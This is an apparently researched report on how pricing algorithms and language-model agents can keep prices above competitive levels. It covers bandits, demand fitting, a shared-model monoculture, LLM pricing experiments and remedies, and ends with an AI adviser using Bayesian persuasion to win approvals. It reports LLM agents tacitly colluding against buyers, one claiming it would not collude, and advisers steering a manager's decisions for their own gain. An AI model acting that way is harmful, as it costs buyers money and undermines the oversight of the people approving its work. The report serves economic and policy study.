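At the competitive price of 0.4, a seller sells 0.36 units and earns 0.144. At 0.8, it sells 0.24 units and earns 0.192, which is 0.048 more. Buyers pay 0.4 more for each of the 0.24 units they still buy, which costs them 0.096. They also stop buying 0.12 units that were worth between 0.4 and 0.8 to them, which loses them another 0.024 of surplus. Their total loss is 0.12, two and a half times the seller's gain, so the higher price reduces the combined surplus of buyers and seller by 0.072.

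Hansen and colleagues point out that because both sellers gain, firms may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified", that is, to deliberately keep using algorithms that ignore rivals. This arrangement could break down if a seller switched to a better algorithm and discovered the gain from undercutting.

### When it happens and when it doesn't

The full simulations used all 91 prices and a refined version of UCB. Each ran for 2 million periods, and Hansen and colleagues repeated each setting 500 times with different random draws.

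| Noise added to profit | Median price | Median gap between the sellers' prices | Runs with prices within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ±10 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 3% |
| Up to ±1 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 25% |
| Up to ±0.1 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 69% |

When there is little noise, each experiment is informative, and the two algorithms learn similar things at similar times. With heavy noise, their records differ, so they try low prices at different times. A seller earns more when it alone charges a low price, and its algorithm learns that lower prices are more profitable. In the least noisy setting, sellers earned only 81% of what they could have earned with the best response to their rival's prices.

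Deliberate randomness also keeps prices down. Hansen and colleagues tested the ε-greedy algorithm, which chose a random price 1% of the time and otherwise the price with the best average profit. Prices stayed at about 0.41 at every noise level. When they made one seller immediately copy the other's price, prices were about as high as a monopolist's.

In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) found the same pattern across families of bandit algorithms playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the long run, collusive-looking behaviour always emerged when both players' algorithms were deterministic, sometimes emerged when their randomness faded away, and never emerged when both kept choosing at random some of the time. These algorithms never use competitors' prices, so a rule that forbids pricing algorithms from using them might not prevent high prices.

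Hansen and colleagues also looked for the pattern in real prices, using data on 830 products on Amazon. For many products, the correlation between the top two sellers' prices was near 0 or near 1. For products with the steadiest demand, the two sellers' prices tended to be more correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices, as the simulations would predict. But this is weak evidence for the mechanism, because the data don't include the sellers' costs or show which algorithms they used, and two sellers who buy from the same wholesaler would also have correlated prices.

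### Sellers who fit a demand curve

The length of the UCB simulations is another reason for caution. Hansen and colleagues give 15 minutes as an example of a period, and 2 million such periods would last 57 years. Many firms use a simpler method. They fit a demand curve to their past prices and sales, charge the price that would maximise profit on that curve, add the result to their data and repeat.

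Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt showed in 2015 that sellers who estimate demand and set prices without considering rivals can end up below, at or above the competitive price. The result depends partly on what the sellers already know. They reach the competitive price if they know the true slope of the demand curve and estimate only the intercept, but they reach the monopoly price if they know the intercept and estimate only the slope.

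Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, studied which outcome to expect when sellers know neither. Their sellers first set prices at random, independently of one another, and then start fitting curves. In one example, each seller's sales equal 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. The competitive price is 2/3 and the monopoly price is 1.

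Suppose both sellers experiment with prices around 0.5. Because the experiments are independent, the first fitted curves have roughly the right slope, and both sellers raise their price to about 0.625, the best reply to a rival at 0.5. Since both prices rose together, sales in each seller's data seem to have held up well at the higher price. The next fitted curves are therefore flatter, and both sellers raise their prices again, which adds more correlated price movement to the data.

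Baek and colleagues prove that, with enough data, prices end above the competitive level if every seller's average starting price is above its best reply to the others' average, or if every seller's is below it. Starting prices of 0.75 and 0.85 meet this condition because both are above the sellers' best replies, which are 0.71 and 0.69. Starting prices of 0.5 and 0.9 don't, because one is below the seller's best reply and the other is above it. With two sellers, at least a quarter of possible starting combinations meet the condition.

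When all sellers start from the same average price, experiment only slightly and continue for a long time, a lower starting price can lead to a higher final price. Sellers that start below the competitive price end at the monopoly price, while those that start between the competitive and monopoly prices stay roughly where they started. In the example, buyers would eventually pay 1 if the sellers started at 0.5, but only 0.7 if they started at 0.7. From a low start, joint increases flatten the curves, which leads to more joint increases. From a start between the two prices, the sellers first cut prices together, but these cuts also flatten the curves, which soon stops the fall.

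When sellers start near the competitive price, chance can determine where their prices end up. In 2,500 simulations where both sellers started around 0.66, prices stayed near the competitive level in about a quarter of the runs and moved close to the monopoly level in the rest.

Larger initial experiments bring prices closer to the competitive level, because they give each seller more data in which only its own price moved. According to Baek and colleagues, Light and Wang (2026) found that sellers who never stop making independent random changes to their prices reach the competitive price, unless something else links their experiments.

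#### A test on Boston rents

Baek and colleagues also simulated the rental market in Greater Boston, using survey data on 801 representative homes and 920 households. They treated each home as a separate firm that fits a demand curve to its own history. The simulation was much messier than the theory because households differed in their tastes and sensitivity to price, and homes differed in quality and cost. A single owner of all the homes would have charged about 25% more than the competitive rents.

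The homes were priced randomly for 50 periods and by curve fitting for 450. For most starting levels between 20% below and 30% above the competitive rents, the median rent ended above the competitive level. Rents stayed closest to the competitive level when they started there, and rose most steeply when they started well below it. Most of the increase came within the first 50 periods of curve fitting, far sooner than in the UCB simulations.

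These simulations can't show whether real rents in Boston are too high, because the calibration assumes that the rents in the data were competitive. They also don't reproduce the disputed rental software, because the algorithm learns separately for each simulated home, while the real software has served many landlords at once.

### Two sellers advised by one model

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models two competing sellers who follow pricing advice from the same language model, which its developer periodically retrains on both sellers' results. Cao and Hu later retitled the paper *Collusive Pricing Under LLM* and then *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*. The last title is the most accurate because the sellers never respond to each other and nobody needs to intend the high prices.

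In each round, the model recommends a high or a low price to each seller. In Cao and Hu's main example, each seller earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the seller with the lower price earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. As in the two-price example above, each seller would earn more in a single round by charging the low price, whatever the other charged.

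Two numbers describe the language model. Its propensity is the chance that it is in a high-price mode in a given round, and the mode is the same for both sellers. Its output fidelity is the chance that a recommendation matches the mode. The model makes each recommendation separately, so the sellers can get different ones. Turning down a model's randomness, as firms often do for important decisions, raises its fidelity.

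At each retraining, the developer compares the average profit after high recommendations with the average after low ones, and adjusts the propensity towards whichever did better. This table gives the comparison when the propensity is 50%:

| Output fidelity | Sellers get the same advice | Average profit after high advice | Average profit after low advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 2.37 | 2.63 |
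| 78.9% | 67% | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 2.62 | 2.38 |
| 100% | 100% | 3.00 | 2.00 |

High advice looks better once the sellers get the same advice more than two-thirds of the time, which at this propensity means that the correlation between their recommendations is above 1/3. In general, if r is the ratio of the profit when both prices are high to the profit when both are low, the critical fidelity is

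(1 + √((2 − r)/r)) / 2.

With r = 1.5, this is 0.789. Below that threshold, the propensity falls to zero wherever it starts.

Above it, there are two stable outcomes. At a fidelity of 85%, a model that starts with a propensity below 15.4% ends at zero, while one that starts above that ends at 84.6%. In the second case, each seller gets high advice about 74% of the time. The propensity stays below 100% because when nearly all advice is high, a seller that gets low advice usually undercuts its rival and earns 3.5. These occasional low prices could make the pattern harder for a regulator to detect. The propensity rises to 100% only at perfect fidelity, and then it does so from any starting point above zero.

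The threshold depends on how the developer measures success. Comparing high advice with low advice penalises the high price whenever the sellers' prices differ. If the developer instead chose the propensity that gave the two sellers the highest average profit, it would choose 100% at any fidelity above 50%. At a fidelity of 70%, for example, average profit is 2.70 with a propensity of 100% and 2.30 with a propensity of zero. So a developer that trained the model to maximise its customers' profits would raise prices even where Cao and Hu's learning rule lowers them.

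#### Infrequent retraining

Between retrainings, the developer collects a batch of results. Small batches are noisy, so a chance run of poor results from high prices can push the propensity below the dividing line, after which it tends to fall to zero. Cao and Hu simulated this 20 times for each of four batch sizes, with a fidelity of 85% and a starting propensity of 50%.

| Pricing rounds per batch | Runs that ended with high prices |
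|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 16 | 95% |
| 64 | 100% |

Major developers typically release big updates only every 6 to 12 months, and Cao and Hu conclude that such infrequent retraining can make high prices more likely. But the larger batches of data collected between updates make the outcome more predictable, so for a model that starts below the dividing line, they make low prices more certain. Retraining more often might not make the outcome less predictable, because a service with thousands of sellers could collect a large batch in a few hours.

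The starting point of real models therefore matters, but nobody has measured it. Cao and Hu argue that they probably start above the line, because they have learned from business texts that describe the benefits of coordinated pricing. They also cite an experiment in which language models cooperated 98% of the time when a game was presented as a real business scenario, but 37% when the same game was set in an imaginary world. This is suggestive, but a model that cooperates in a game may not recommend high prices to sellers who ask separately. Cao and Hu's model also has only two sellers and assumes that they give the language model no information about past prices.

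The market moves towards competition whenever sellers' prices follow the model's mode less closely. This could happen if sellers used different AI providers, the provider added randomness to its advice, or sellers followed the advice less often. If each seller replaced one recommendation in five with a coin toss, a fidelity of 85% would fall to 78% (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5), just below the threshold. A single seller has little reason to do this, since erratic prices annoy customers and the benefit of competition goes to buyers.

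### A platform and its sellers

Algorithms with different jobs can also combine to harm buyers. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated an online marketplace where an AI shopping agent chooses products for people. "Vertical" means the parties are at different levels of the market, here a platform and the sellers who use it.

The shopping agent has biases, such as favouring products near the top of a list. The platform decides how to rank products, which ones get badges such as "Top Pick", and whether to display decoys that make another product look better. Six sellers with fixed prices decide how much to bid for a prominent position and how far to tailor their descriptions to the agent's biases. The platform earns money from the winning bid. The platform and the sellers each use Q-learning to increase their own profit, while the shopping agent doesn't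 learn.

Welfare for buyers is the quality of the chosen product minus its price. Affonso ran each version 100 times.

| Who learns | Buyers' average surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (honest ranking and descriptions) | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When both sides learn, buyers lose more than twice the 17.4% they would lose if the two effects added up. This is because the platform's choices change which products benefit from the sellers' slanted descriptions. Those descriptions work best at the top of the ranking. When the platform ranks by quality, the best products are at the top, so the descriptions mostly help good products. But when it ranks by bids, weak products can buy their way to the top and get the same benefit.

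Affonso attributes the gain when only sellers learn to better sellers having higher margins, which let them afford to invest more in their descriptions. This is hard to reconcile with the published profit formula, in which sellers pay for bids but not for tailored descriptions.

In the simulation, the platform's ranking rule determines whether learning by sellers helps or harms buyers. With the weight on bids fixed at values from zero to two-thirds, learning raised buyers' surplus by 7% to 9%. When rankings depended only on bids (a weight of one), it cut surplus by 69%. Affonso describes this change as abrupt, but tested no weights between two-thirds and one, so the harm may set in gradually within that range.

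"Collusion" is a questionable name for this, because the platform and the sellers aren't supposed to compete with each other, and the sellers' profits fall along with buyers' surplus. Affonso states that neither side conditions its behaviour on the other's actions, but the two aren't completely separate, since both learning algorithms receive the recent averages of sellers' bids and manipulation. The harm may not depend on this information, because it also appeared with other learning methods, including Exp3, which doesn't use such information in its standard form.

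The shopping agent's biases appear to be essential to the extra harm from both sides learning together. When Affonso replaced the agent with one that judged products only on quality and price, that harm fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. The original agent is a formula, not a working language model, but the size of its biases comes from tests of real models. In one of those tests, Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of a list 77% of the time. The formula converts this into a bonus of 1.30 for first place, while the combined contribution of quality and price varies by about 0.15. With the weight on quality tripled and the biases made equally strong, the extra harm was 10.6 points.

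Checking the agent's choices only partly protects people. Simulated buyers who overruled half of its recommendations still lost 15.1% of their surplus.

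## Tacit collusion between pricing agents

Bandit algorithms and a shared language model can keep prices high without reacting to what a rival charges. Sellers that see each other's prices can also keep them high through the threat of retaliation. The folk theorem implies that neither seller may find it worthwhile to undercut the other if each expects the other to respond with its own price cut.

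### How patient the sellers have to be

The two sellers from the bandit example, with a competitive price of 0.4 and a monopoly price of 0.8, show when this works. We calculated the figures from that example's sales formula.

As before, each seller earns 0.192 per round if both charge 0.8, and a seller can earn 0.256 by undercutting to about 0.53. If the rival then charges 0.4 in every later round, the undercutter's best option is to charge 0.4 too, which earns it 0.144 per round.

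Whether the extra profit in the first round is worth it depends on the seller's discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Keeping the high price forever is worth

0.192 + 0.192δ + 0.192δ² + … = 0.192/(1 − δ),

while undercutting is worth

0.256 + 0.144δ/(1 − δ).

The first is at least as large as the second if

δ ≥ (0.256 − 0.192)/(0.256 − 0.144) = 0.57.

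The general formula for the threshold is (D − C)/(D − N), where C is the profit from colluding, D the profit from undercutting and N the profit at the competitive price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* derives this formula for sellers who can undercut only by dropping to the competitive price. With that restriction, undercutting would earn 0.240 here and the threshold would be 0.50.

Sellers who aim lower need less patience:

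| Price both charge | Profit for each | Best profit from undercutting | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.165 | 0.169 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.196 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.189 | 0.225 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.192 | 0.256 | 0.57 |

The last price increase, from 0.7 to 0.8, adds only 0.003 to each seller's profit but makes undercutting much more tempting. Prices somewhat below the monopoly level are therefore easier to sustain and nearly as profitable.

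A discount factor of 0.57 is easy to meet. A seller that changes its price daily and could earn 10% a year on its money elsewhere has a discount factor above 0.999. Retaliation doesn't have to last forever either. Undercutting gains a seller 0.064, and each round at the competitive price costs it 0.048, so two rounds of retaliation are enough to deter any seller with a discount factor of at least 0.76.

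Collusion is harder to sustain when price cuts can go unnoticed. If the rival notices a price cut only with probability v, the threshold becomes 0.064/(0.064 + 0.048v). It rises to 0.73 if the rival notices half of all cuts and to 0.84 if it notices a quarter.

Under these conditions, high prices can last, but sellers will not necessarily reach them. Charging 0.4 in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are, so researchers need experiments to find out which outcome a particular kind of agent reaches.

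### From Q-learning to language models

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) is the standard demonstration of tacit collusion between pricing algorithms. Q-learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market and, with enough time to learn, kept them above the competitive level. They punished price cuts with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds.

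*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) argues that firms might not use such algorithms because the algorithms need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them. A language model needs no training in the particular market, so Fish and colleagues tested whether it would also keep prices high. The results here come from the extended version of August 2026.

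Two sellers with similar products each used a separate GPT-4 agent to set its price in each of 300 rounds. GPT-4 was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price for a seller without competitors. Every round, an agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for up to 100 past rounds. It also saw the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. The instructions, in everyday language, were to maximise long-run profit. They included nothing about how demand worked, cooperating or retaliating, or whether the competitor was a computer.

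Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions and ran each 21 times. In the first, the profit wording, they also told the agent not to do anything that undermines profitability. In the second, the undercutting wording, they also told it that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

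Prices ended above the competitive level with both wordings. With the undercutting wording, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the profit wording, prices were substantially higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and the sellers' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. The undercutting wording added nothing the agents didn't already know. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the profit wording whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, they answered yes 20 times out of 20.

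Fish and colleagues also added to the undercutting wording that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In economic theory, this should make retaliation less of a deterrent, but the average price was again 1.69, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. Mentioning later profit may have drawn the agents' attention to the future, even though the instruction described that profit as less desirable.

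The wording of the instructions also affected profits in auctions. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, and the winner paid its own bid. On average, each agent earned 11.5% of the item's value per auction when the instructions pointed out that lower winning bids mean higher profits, and 0.6% when they pointed out that higher bids win more often.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, using the profit wording and with reasoning set to high. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, so the effect persisted after two years of progress in language models.

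*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) replicated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect. It used the same two wordings of the instructions, which differ by a sentence or two. With the profit wording, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting wording, the average price was below the competitive level.

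### Fear of a price war

The agents' written plans suggest why they kept prices high, but a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. Fish and colleagues therefore developed a test they call implantation. They returned a finished run to an earlier round, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. They changed nothing else about the market.

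They did this with three such sentences in 12 early rounds of every run, for both agents, which gave 3,024 comparisons. The implanted sentences raised the price by 0.039 on average. The increase was 0.058 for agents with the undercutting wording and 0.020 for those with the profit wording, which may already have tended to avoid price wars.

Erasing the insights could have changed prices by itself, but prices fell by 0.038 when Fish and colleagues erased them in the same way and implanted sentences in favour of undercutting. The content of the sentences therefore affected prices. It is less clear how much of the overall price increase this explains, because the effects are small compared with the monopoly markup of 0.92, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war.

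The agents' actual retaliation was mild. With the profit wording, when one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other's price was on average about 0.01 lower in the next round. Agents also tended to stay near their own previous price, so if the first seller's cut were permanent, the other's price would eventually fall by about 0.02. By this report's calculation, a seller at the monopoly price could permanently cut its price to 1.66 and raise its profit from about 34 to 39 per round, even after such a response. Either the agents would react more sharply to a large cut than these averages suggest, or the high prices depended on sellers expecting retaliation that their rivals would not have carried out.

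A manager who had to approve each price would probably accept this reasoning. One of the plans recommended avoiding drastic price drops because a price war could reduce profits, which is ordinary business advice. The manager could not tell from the plan that the rival's agent was following the same advice.

### What weakens collusion

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tests the theory by giving language models different degrees of patience and information. It uses the same market as Fish and colleagues' main experiment. The agents ran on an openly available DeepSeek model, and their instructions specified a discount factor of 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for impatient ones. Each combination had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

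| The two sellers' agents | Average price | Above the competitive price of 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, one on a model less than half the size | 1.78 | 21% |
| A patient language model and a Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |

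Differences in patience and information reduced prices, as the theory predicts, but not to the competitive level. In theory, a single impatient seller should end the collusion altogether. In the run the paper describes in detail, the impatient agent charged about 1.60, though its most profitable price was about 1.55 by this report's calculation. Part of the remaining 10% may therefore come from the agents' imprecise calculation.

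A difference in model size hardly affected the final price, although the agents took more than twice as long to reach it. The larger model tended to hold its price steady and the smaller one learned to follow. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning algorithm was more disruptive because the algorithm kept changing its price and did not respond to the language model's attempts to keep prices stable.

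A 22% price increase, from the competitive level of 1.47 to 1.80, reduces buyers' surplus by about 41%, by this report's calculation.

The number of sellers had a less regular effect. Three patient agents charged 36% more than the competitive price, four charged 11% more and five 3% more. But the paper compares all of these prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price would be lower with more sellers. The last two columns of this table are this report's own calculations.

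| Patient agents | Average price | Above 1.47 | Competitive price for this number of sellers | Above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Three agents reached exactly the price that a monopolist with three products would charge. Five agents never settled on a common price. The figure for them is the lowest price in the final round, which was still well above the competitive level for five sellers.

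Collusion weakened with four and five agents, apparently because they had trouble settling on a price. Impatience can't explain it, because keeping prices high would have been worthwhile for the larger groups too. Sustaining the monopoly price in this market requires a discount factor of about 0.39 with two sellers and 0.62 with five, and all of these agents had instructions to use 0.95.

The effects of these differences may also depend on the model. In five runs per combination with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 2.31, above the monopoly price of 1.92. As before, unequal patience and unequal information lowered the price, to 2.00 and 2.09 respectively, but it stayed above the monopoly price in both cases.

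### Markets that mix different models

Competing firms may buy their pricing agents from different AI companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* examines this with four sellers and four inexpensive models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. It covers 11 combinations, each with 20 runs of 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

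In this table, a profit index of 0 means sellers earn as much as they would at the competitive price, and 1 means they earn as much as a monopoly would. Buyers' surplus is scaled to be 1 at the competitive price and 0 at the monopoly price.

| Models running the four sellers | Average price | Profit index | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
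| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Of the 11 combinations, Gemini and Claude was the most profitable for sellers, while the market with one of each of the four models was close to competitive. Most differences between mixed markets and their single-model counterparts could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. The evidence for a difference is strongest for the four-model market.

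Much of the outcome depended on where prices started and when they stopped moving. In every run, all Gemini agents opened at 3.00 and all Claude agents at 2.50. Both cut their prices during roughly the first 30 rounds and then mostly left them alone. The GPT agents kept adjusting theirs, and only 11 of the 100 runs that included them reached a stable price, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them.

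The sellers that kept the price high gained less from it than the sellers that undercut them. When Gemini and DeepSeek agents shared a market, the Gemini agents charged an average of 1.85 and the DeepSeek agents 1.79. The lower price attracted enough buyers to give each DeepSeek seller a considerably higher profit. After round 30, Gemini agents responded to being undercut with a price cut only 22% of the time, so the DeepSeek agents kept their advantage.

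This resembles what economists call price leadership, where one firm keeps its price high and the others profit by charging slightly less. It differs from the theory of retaliation, in which undercutting doesn't pay. An authority looking for the firm that gained most would find a follower rather than the firm that kept the price up.

### The same kind of model, connected differently

The information an agent receives can matter as much as its model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where two sellers offer identical products and the cheaper one gets all the buyers. In a single round, competition should push the price down almost to cost.

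One study compared two ways of using a language model to set prices. A full-record agent reads the history of past rounds, including its rival's prices, and sets a price each round. A summary agent reads only a summary of its own results. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it decides how often to charge each price on a list, and a program draws prices at random with those frequencies.

When two full-record agents competed, buyers received 15% of the total surplus. When two summary agents competed, buyers received 95%.

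To find out which difference was responsible, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market like Fish and colleagues'. Whether the agent named a single price or a set of probabilities made little difference. Either hiding the rival's prices or replacing the full history with a summary cut the price increase by roughly half. The agents' written plans are consistent with this. Nearly all of them discussed the rival when agents had the full history and saw the rival's prices, but very few did when agents had a summary and did not see those prices.

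However, hiding prices does not reliably prevent collusion. In one run, a full-record agent faced an agent that saw only a summary without its rival's prices. The second agent could tell from its own sales that high prices were still profitable, and it raised its prices after the first agent did. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds, compared with a competitive price of around 0.11 and a ceiling of 0.36. In a run where the second agent could see its rival's prices, the market price reached 0.356. These are single runs, so they show what can happen but not how often.

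A firm might choose either a summary agent or a full-record agent. Against four standard learning algorithms, summary agents earned 71% to 72% of the sellers' combined profit, mostly by undercutting the algorithms' prices. A full-record agent did well against a slow learner. It did badly against an algorithm that used its rival's prices to calculate what every possible price would have earned. That algorithm priced just below the agent's high price and took 71% of the profit. The agent gave up its high price after about 200 rounds.

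### Whether this is collusion

Researchers define "collusion" differently. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without a human having designed them to do so. By that standard, even Hansen and colleagues' bandits collude. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term because collusion in competition law generally requires an agreement, and these agents made none.

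Tacit collusion requires agents to respond to each other's moves, and two findings suggest that some agents do. Changing the discount factor in the instructions from 0 to 0.95 raised prices from the competitive level to 22% above it, which would be expected if agents weigh an immediate gain against later retaliation. Prices also rose when Fish and colleagues implanted a concern about price wars in the agents.

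Other results look less like successful collusion than like agents failing to search for a better price. In 4 of the 20 runs with only Gemini agents, all four sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half of its competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but any of them could have earned more by cutting its price, and the group's total profit could have risen if all four had cut theirs. The GPT agents drifted to prices above the monopoly level and almost never wrote about cooperation. In both cases, buyers were worse off than under a monopoly. Some economists also attribute the high prices of Q-learning algorithms to a failure to search.

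Learning algorithms also don't always reach high prices. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard algorithms with each other and with copies of themselves, for 10 million rounds per market. Of the 21 pairings without the UCB bandit, 20 ended in the competitive range. One of the seven, PPO, is designed to maximise total reward over time, so pursuing long-run profit is not enough to produce high prices. Two UCB bandits kept prices near the ceiling, in line with Hansen and colleagues' results. But many of the competitive markets took hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach competitive prices, and buyers would pay high prices until then.

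All of these markets are highly simplified. Costs are constant, the same few sellers meet every round, and no new sellers enter. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high even when they made demand fluctuate or gave one seller a better product. But they did not test what happens when new sellers can enter, as high profits would normally encourage them to do.

The evidence for tacit collusion is reasonably good when agents are patient and see each other's prices, and much weaker in other cases of high prices. The distinction hardly matters to buyers, who pay the same either way, but it affects which remedies would work. Making retaliation harder would help against tacit collusion, but would do little about an agent whose price stays high because it never tries a lower one.

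### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude, but the results conflict. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that such an instruction lowered the price charged by two patient GPT-5-mini agents from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. By this report's calculation, each seller would earn about a tenth of its competitive profit at that price, so few firms would want to use such an agent.

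In *Institutional AI*, a written ban on collusion had no reliable effect. The experiment used models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, including GPT-5 Mini, in a market where two firms chose how much of two goods to produce. The different result may come from the type of market or the wording of the ban. Dividing up products may also be harder for a model to recognise as collusion than charging a high price.

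Asking an agent about its intentions does not help predict whether it will collude. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

*Institutional AI* also tested a ban with enforcement. A separate program checked the firms' output for signs that they had divided the market, and penalties rose from a warning to a fine to suspension. Firms could return to good standing by changing their behaviour. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The study measured collusion by how far each firm specialised in one good, so this result does not show how much buyers gained.

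According to the paper, a sanction deters collusion only if the chance of triggering it, multiplied by its cost, is at least as large as the extra profit from collusion. In the example at the start of this section, colluding earns each seller an extra 0.048 per round. If an authority catches colluding sellers in one round out of ten, the sanction has to cost each of them at least 0.48, or ten rounds of extra profit.

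Garra compared three remedies in the same pricing market. The first warned the agents in their instructions that the market was under observation. The second deducted damages from each seller's profit that grew with how far and how long its prices had exceeded the competitive level. The agents saw their reduced profits but not the rule behind them. The last added a third seller that chose its prices at random around 1.47. The table shows the results for the profit wording, with seven runs each.

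| Remedy | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Damages | 1.51 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.38 | 0 of 7 |

Damages worked better than a warning, and by the last 50 rounds they took less than 5% of the sellers' profit on average. But the rule calculates damages from the competitive and monopoly prices, which a real authority would have to estimate. If an estimate were too low, the authority would punish honest sellers.

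Some remedies also depend on the seller, who profits from not using them. For example, a warning in the agent's instructions works only if the seller includes it, and an outsider may have no way of checking whether it is there.

The random seller had the largest effect, but using one in a real market would require someone to run a business that sets its prices partly by chance. It probably worked largely because its prices did not depend on what the others charged. In the experiments with more sellers, the price rose to 2.00 when the third seller was another patient language model.

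## Several AI advisers and one person who must approve

A pricing agent can raise prices without persuading anybody, but an AI agent whose work needs approval has to influence a person's decision. It can do this without lying, even if the person is perfectly rational and knows the agent's goal.

### One adviser who gains from every approval

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) demonstrates this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants the right verdict. The same numbers apply to a manager who approves or rejects proposals. Out of every 100 proposals, 30 are good and 70 are bad. The manager can't tell them apart, and approves a proposal if it is at least 50% likely to be good. An AI adviser can find out which are good, and it gains 1 from every approval, whatever the proposal's quality.

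Without advice, the manager rejects everything and is right about 70 proposals. If the adviser revealed all it knew, the manager would approve the 30 good ones. But the adviser can double the number of approvals by recommending 30 bad proposals along with the good ones. Each recommended proposal is then exactly 50% likely to be good, so the manager approves all 60. The manager rejects the other 40, which are certainly bad.

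The manager is now right about 70 of the 100 proposals (the 30 good ones and the 40 rejected ones), which is no better than with no advice. The approval rate has risen from 0 to 60%, and the adviser has received all the benefit.

The adviser can't push approvals above 60%, because a rational manager's beliefs have to average out to the true rate of 30%. If the manager approves a share q of proposals, and each is at least 50% likely to be good, then 0.5q can't exceed 0.3. In general, if a share p of proposals is good and the manager's threshold is t, approvals can reach p/t. (People in Lalmohammed's simulation have no such threshold, since their chance of approving rises gradually with an output's score.)

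A manager who could commit to a stricter standard would do better. With a threshold of 75%, the adviser's best plan is to recommend the 30 good proposals and only 10 bad ones, and the manager is right 90 times out of 100. This commitment is hard to keep because the manager would have to turn down proposals that are, say, 60% likely to be good.

The example assumes that the adviser chooses its method before it knows the results, that the manager knows the method, and that the adviser reports the results honestly. A manager who trusted every recommendation could do much worse, and would be right only 30 times if the adviser recommended all 100 proposals.

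*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies an AI adviser that reports on many yes-or-no questions at once and gains from every "yes". If the questions are statistically independent, the person again gains nothing from the adviser's best plan. If they are related, the person may gain something, because advice on one question also reveals information about others and the adviser can't fine-tune each answer separately. Even then, the advice removes at most half of the mistakes the person would make without it. The manager, who would make 30 mistakes per 100 proposals without advice, would still make at least 15.

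### Adding an adviser who loses from approval

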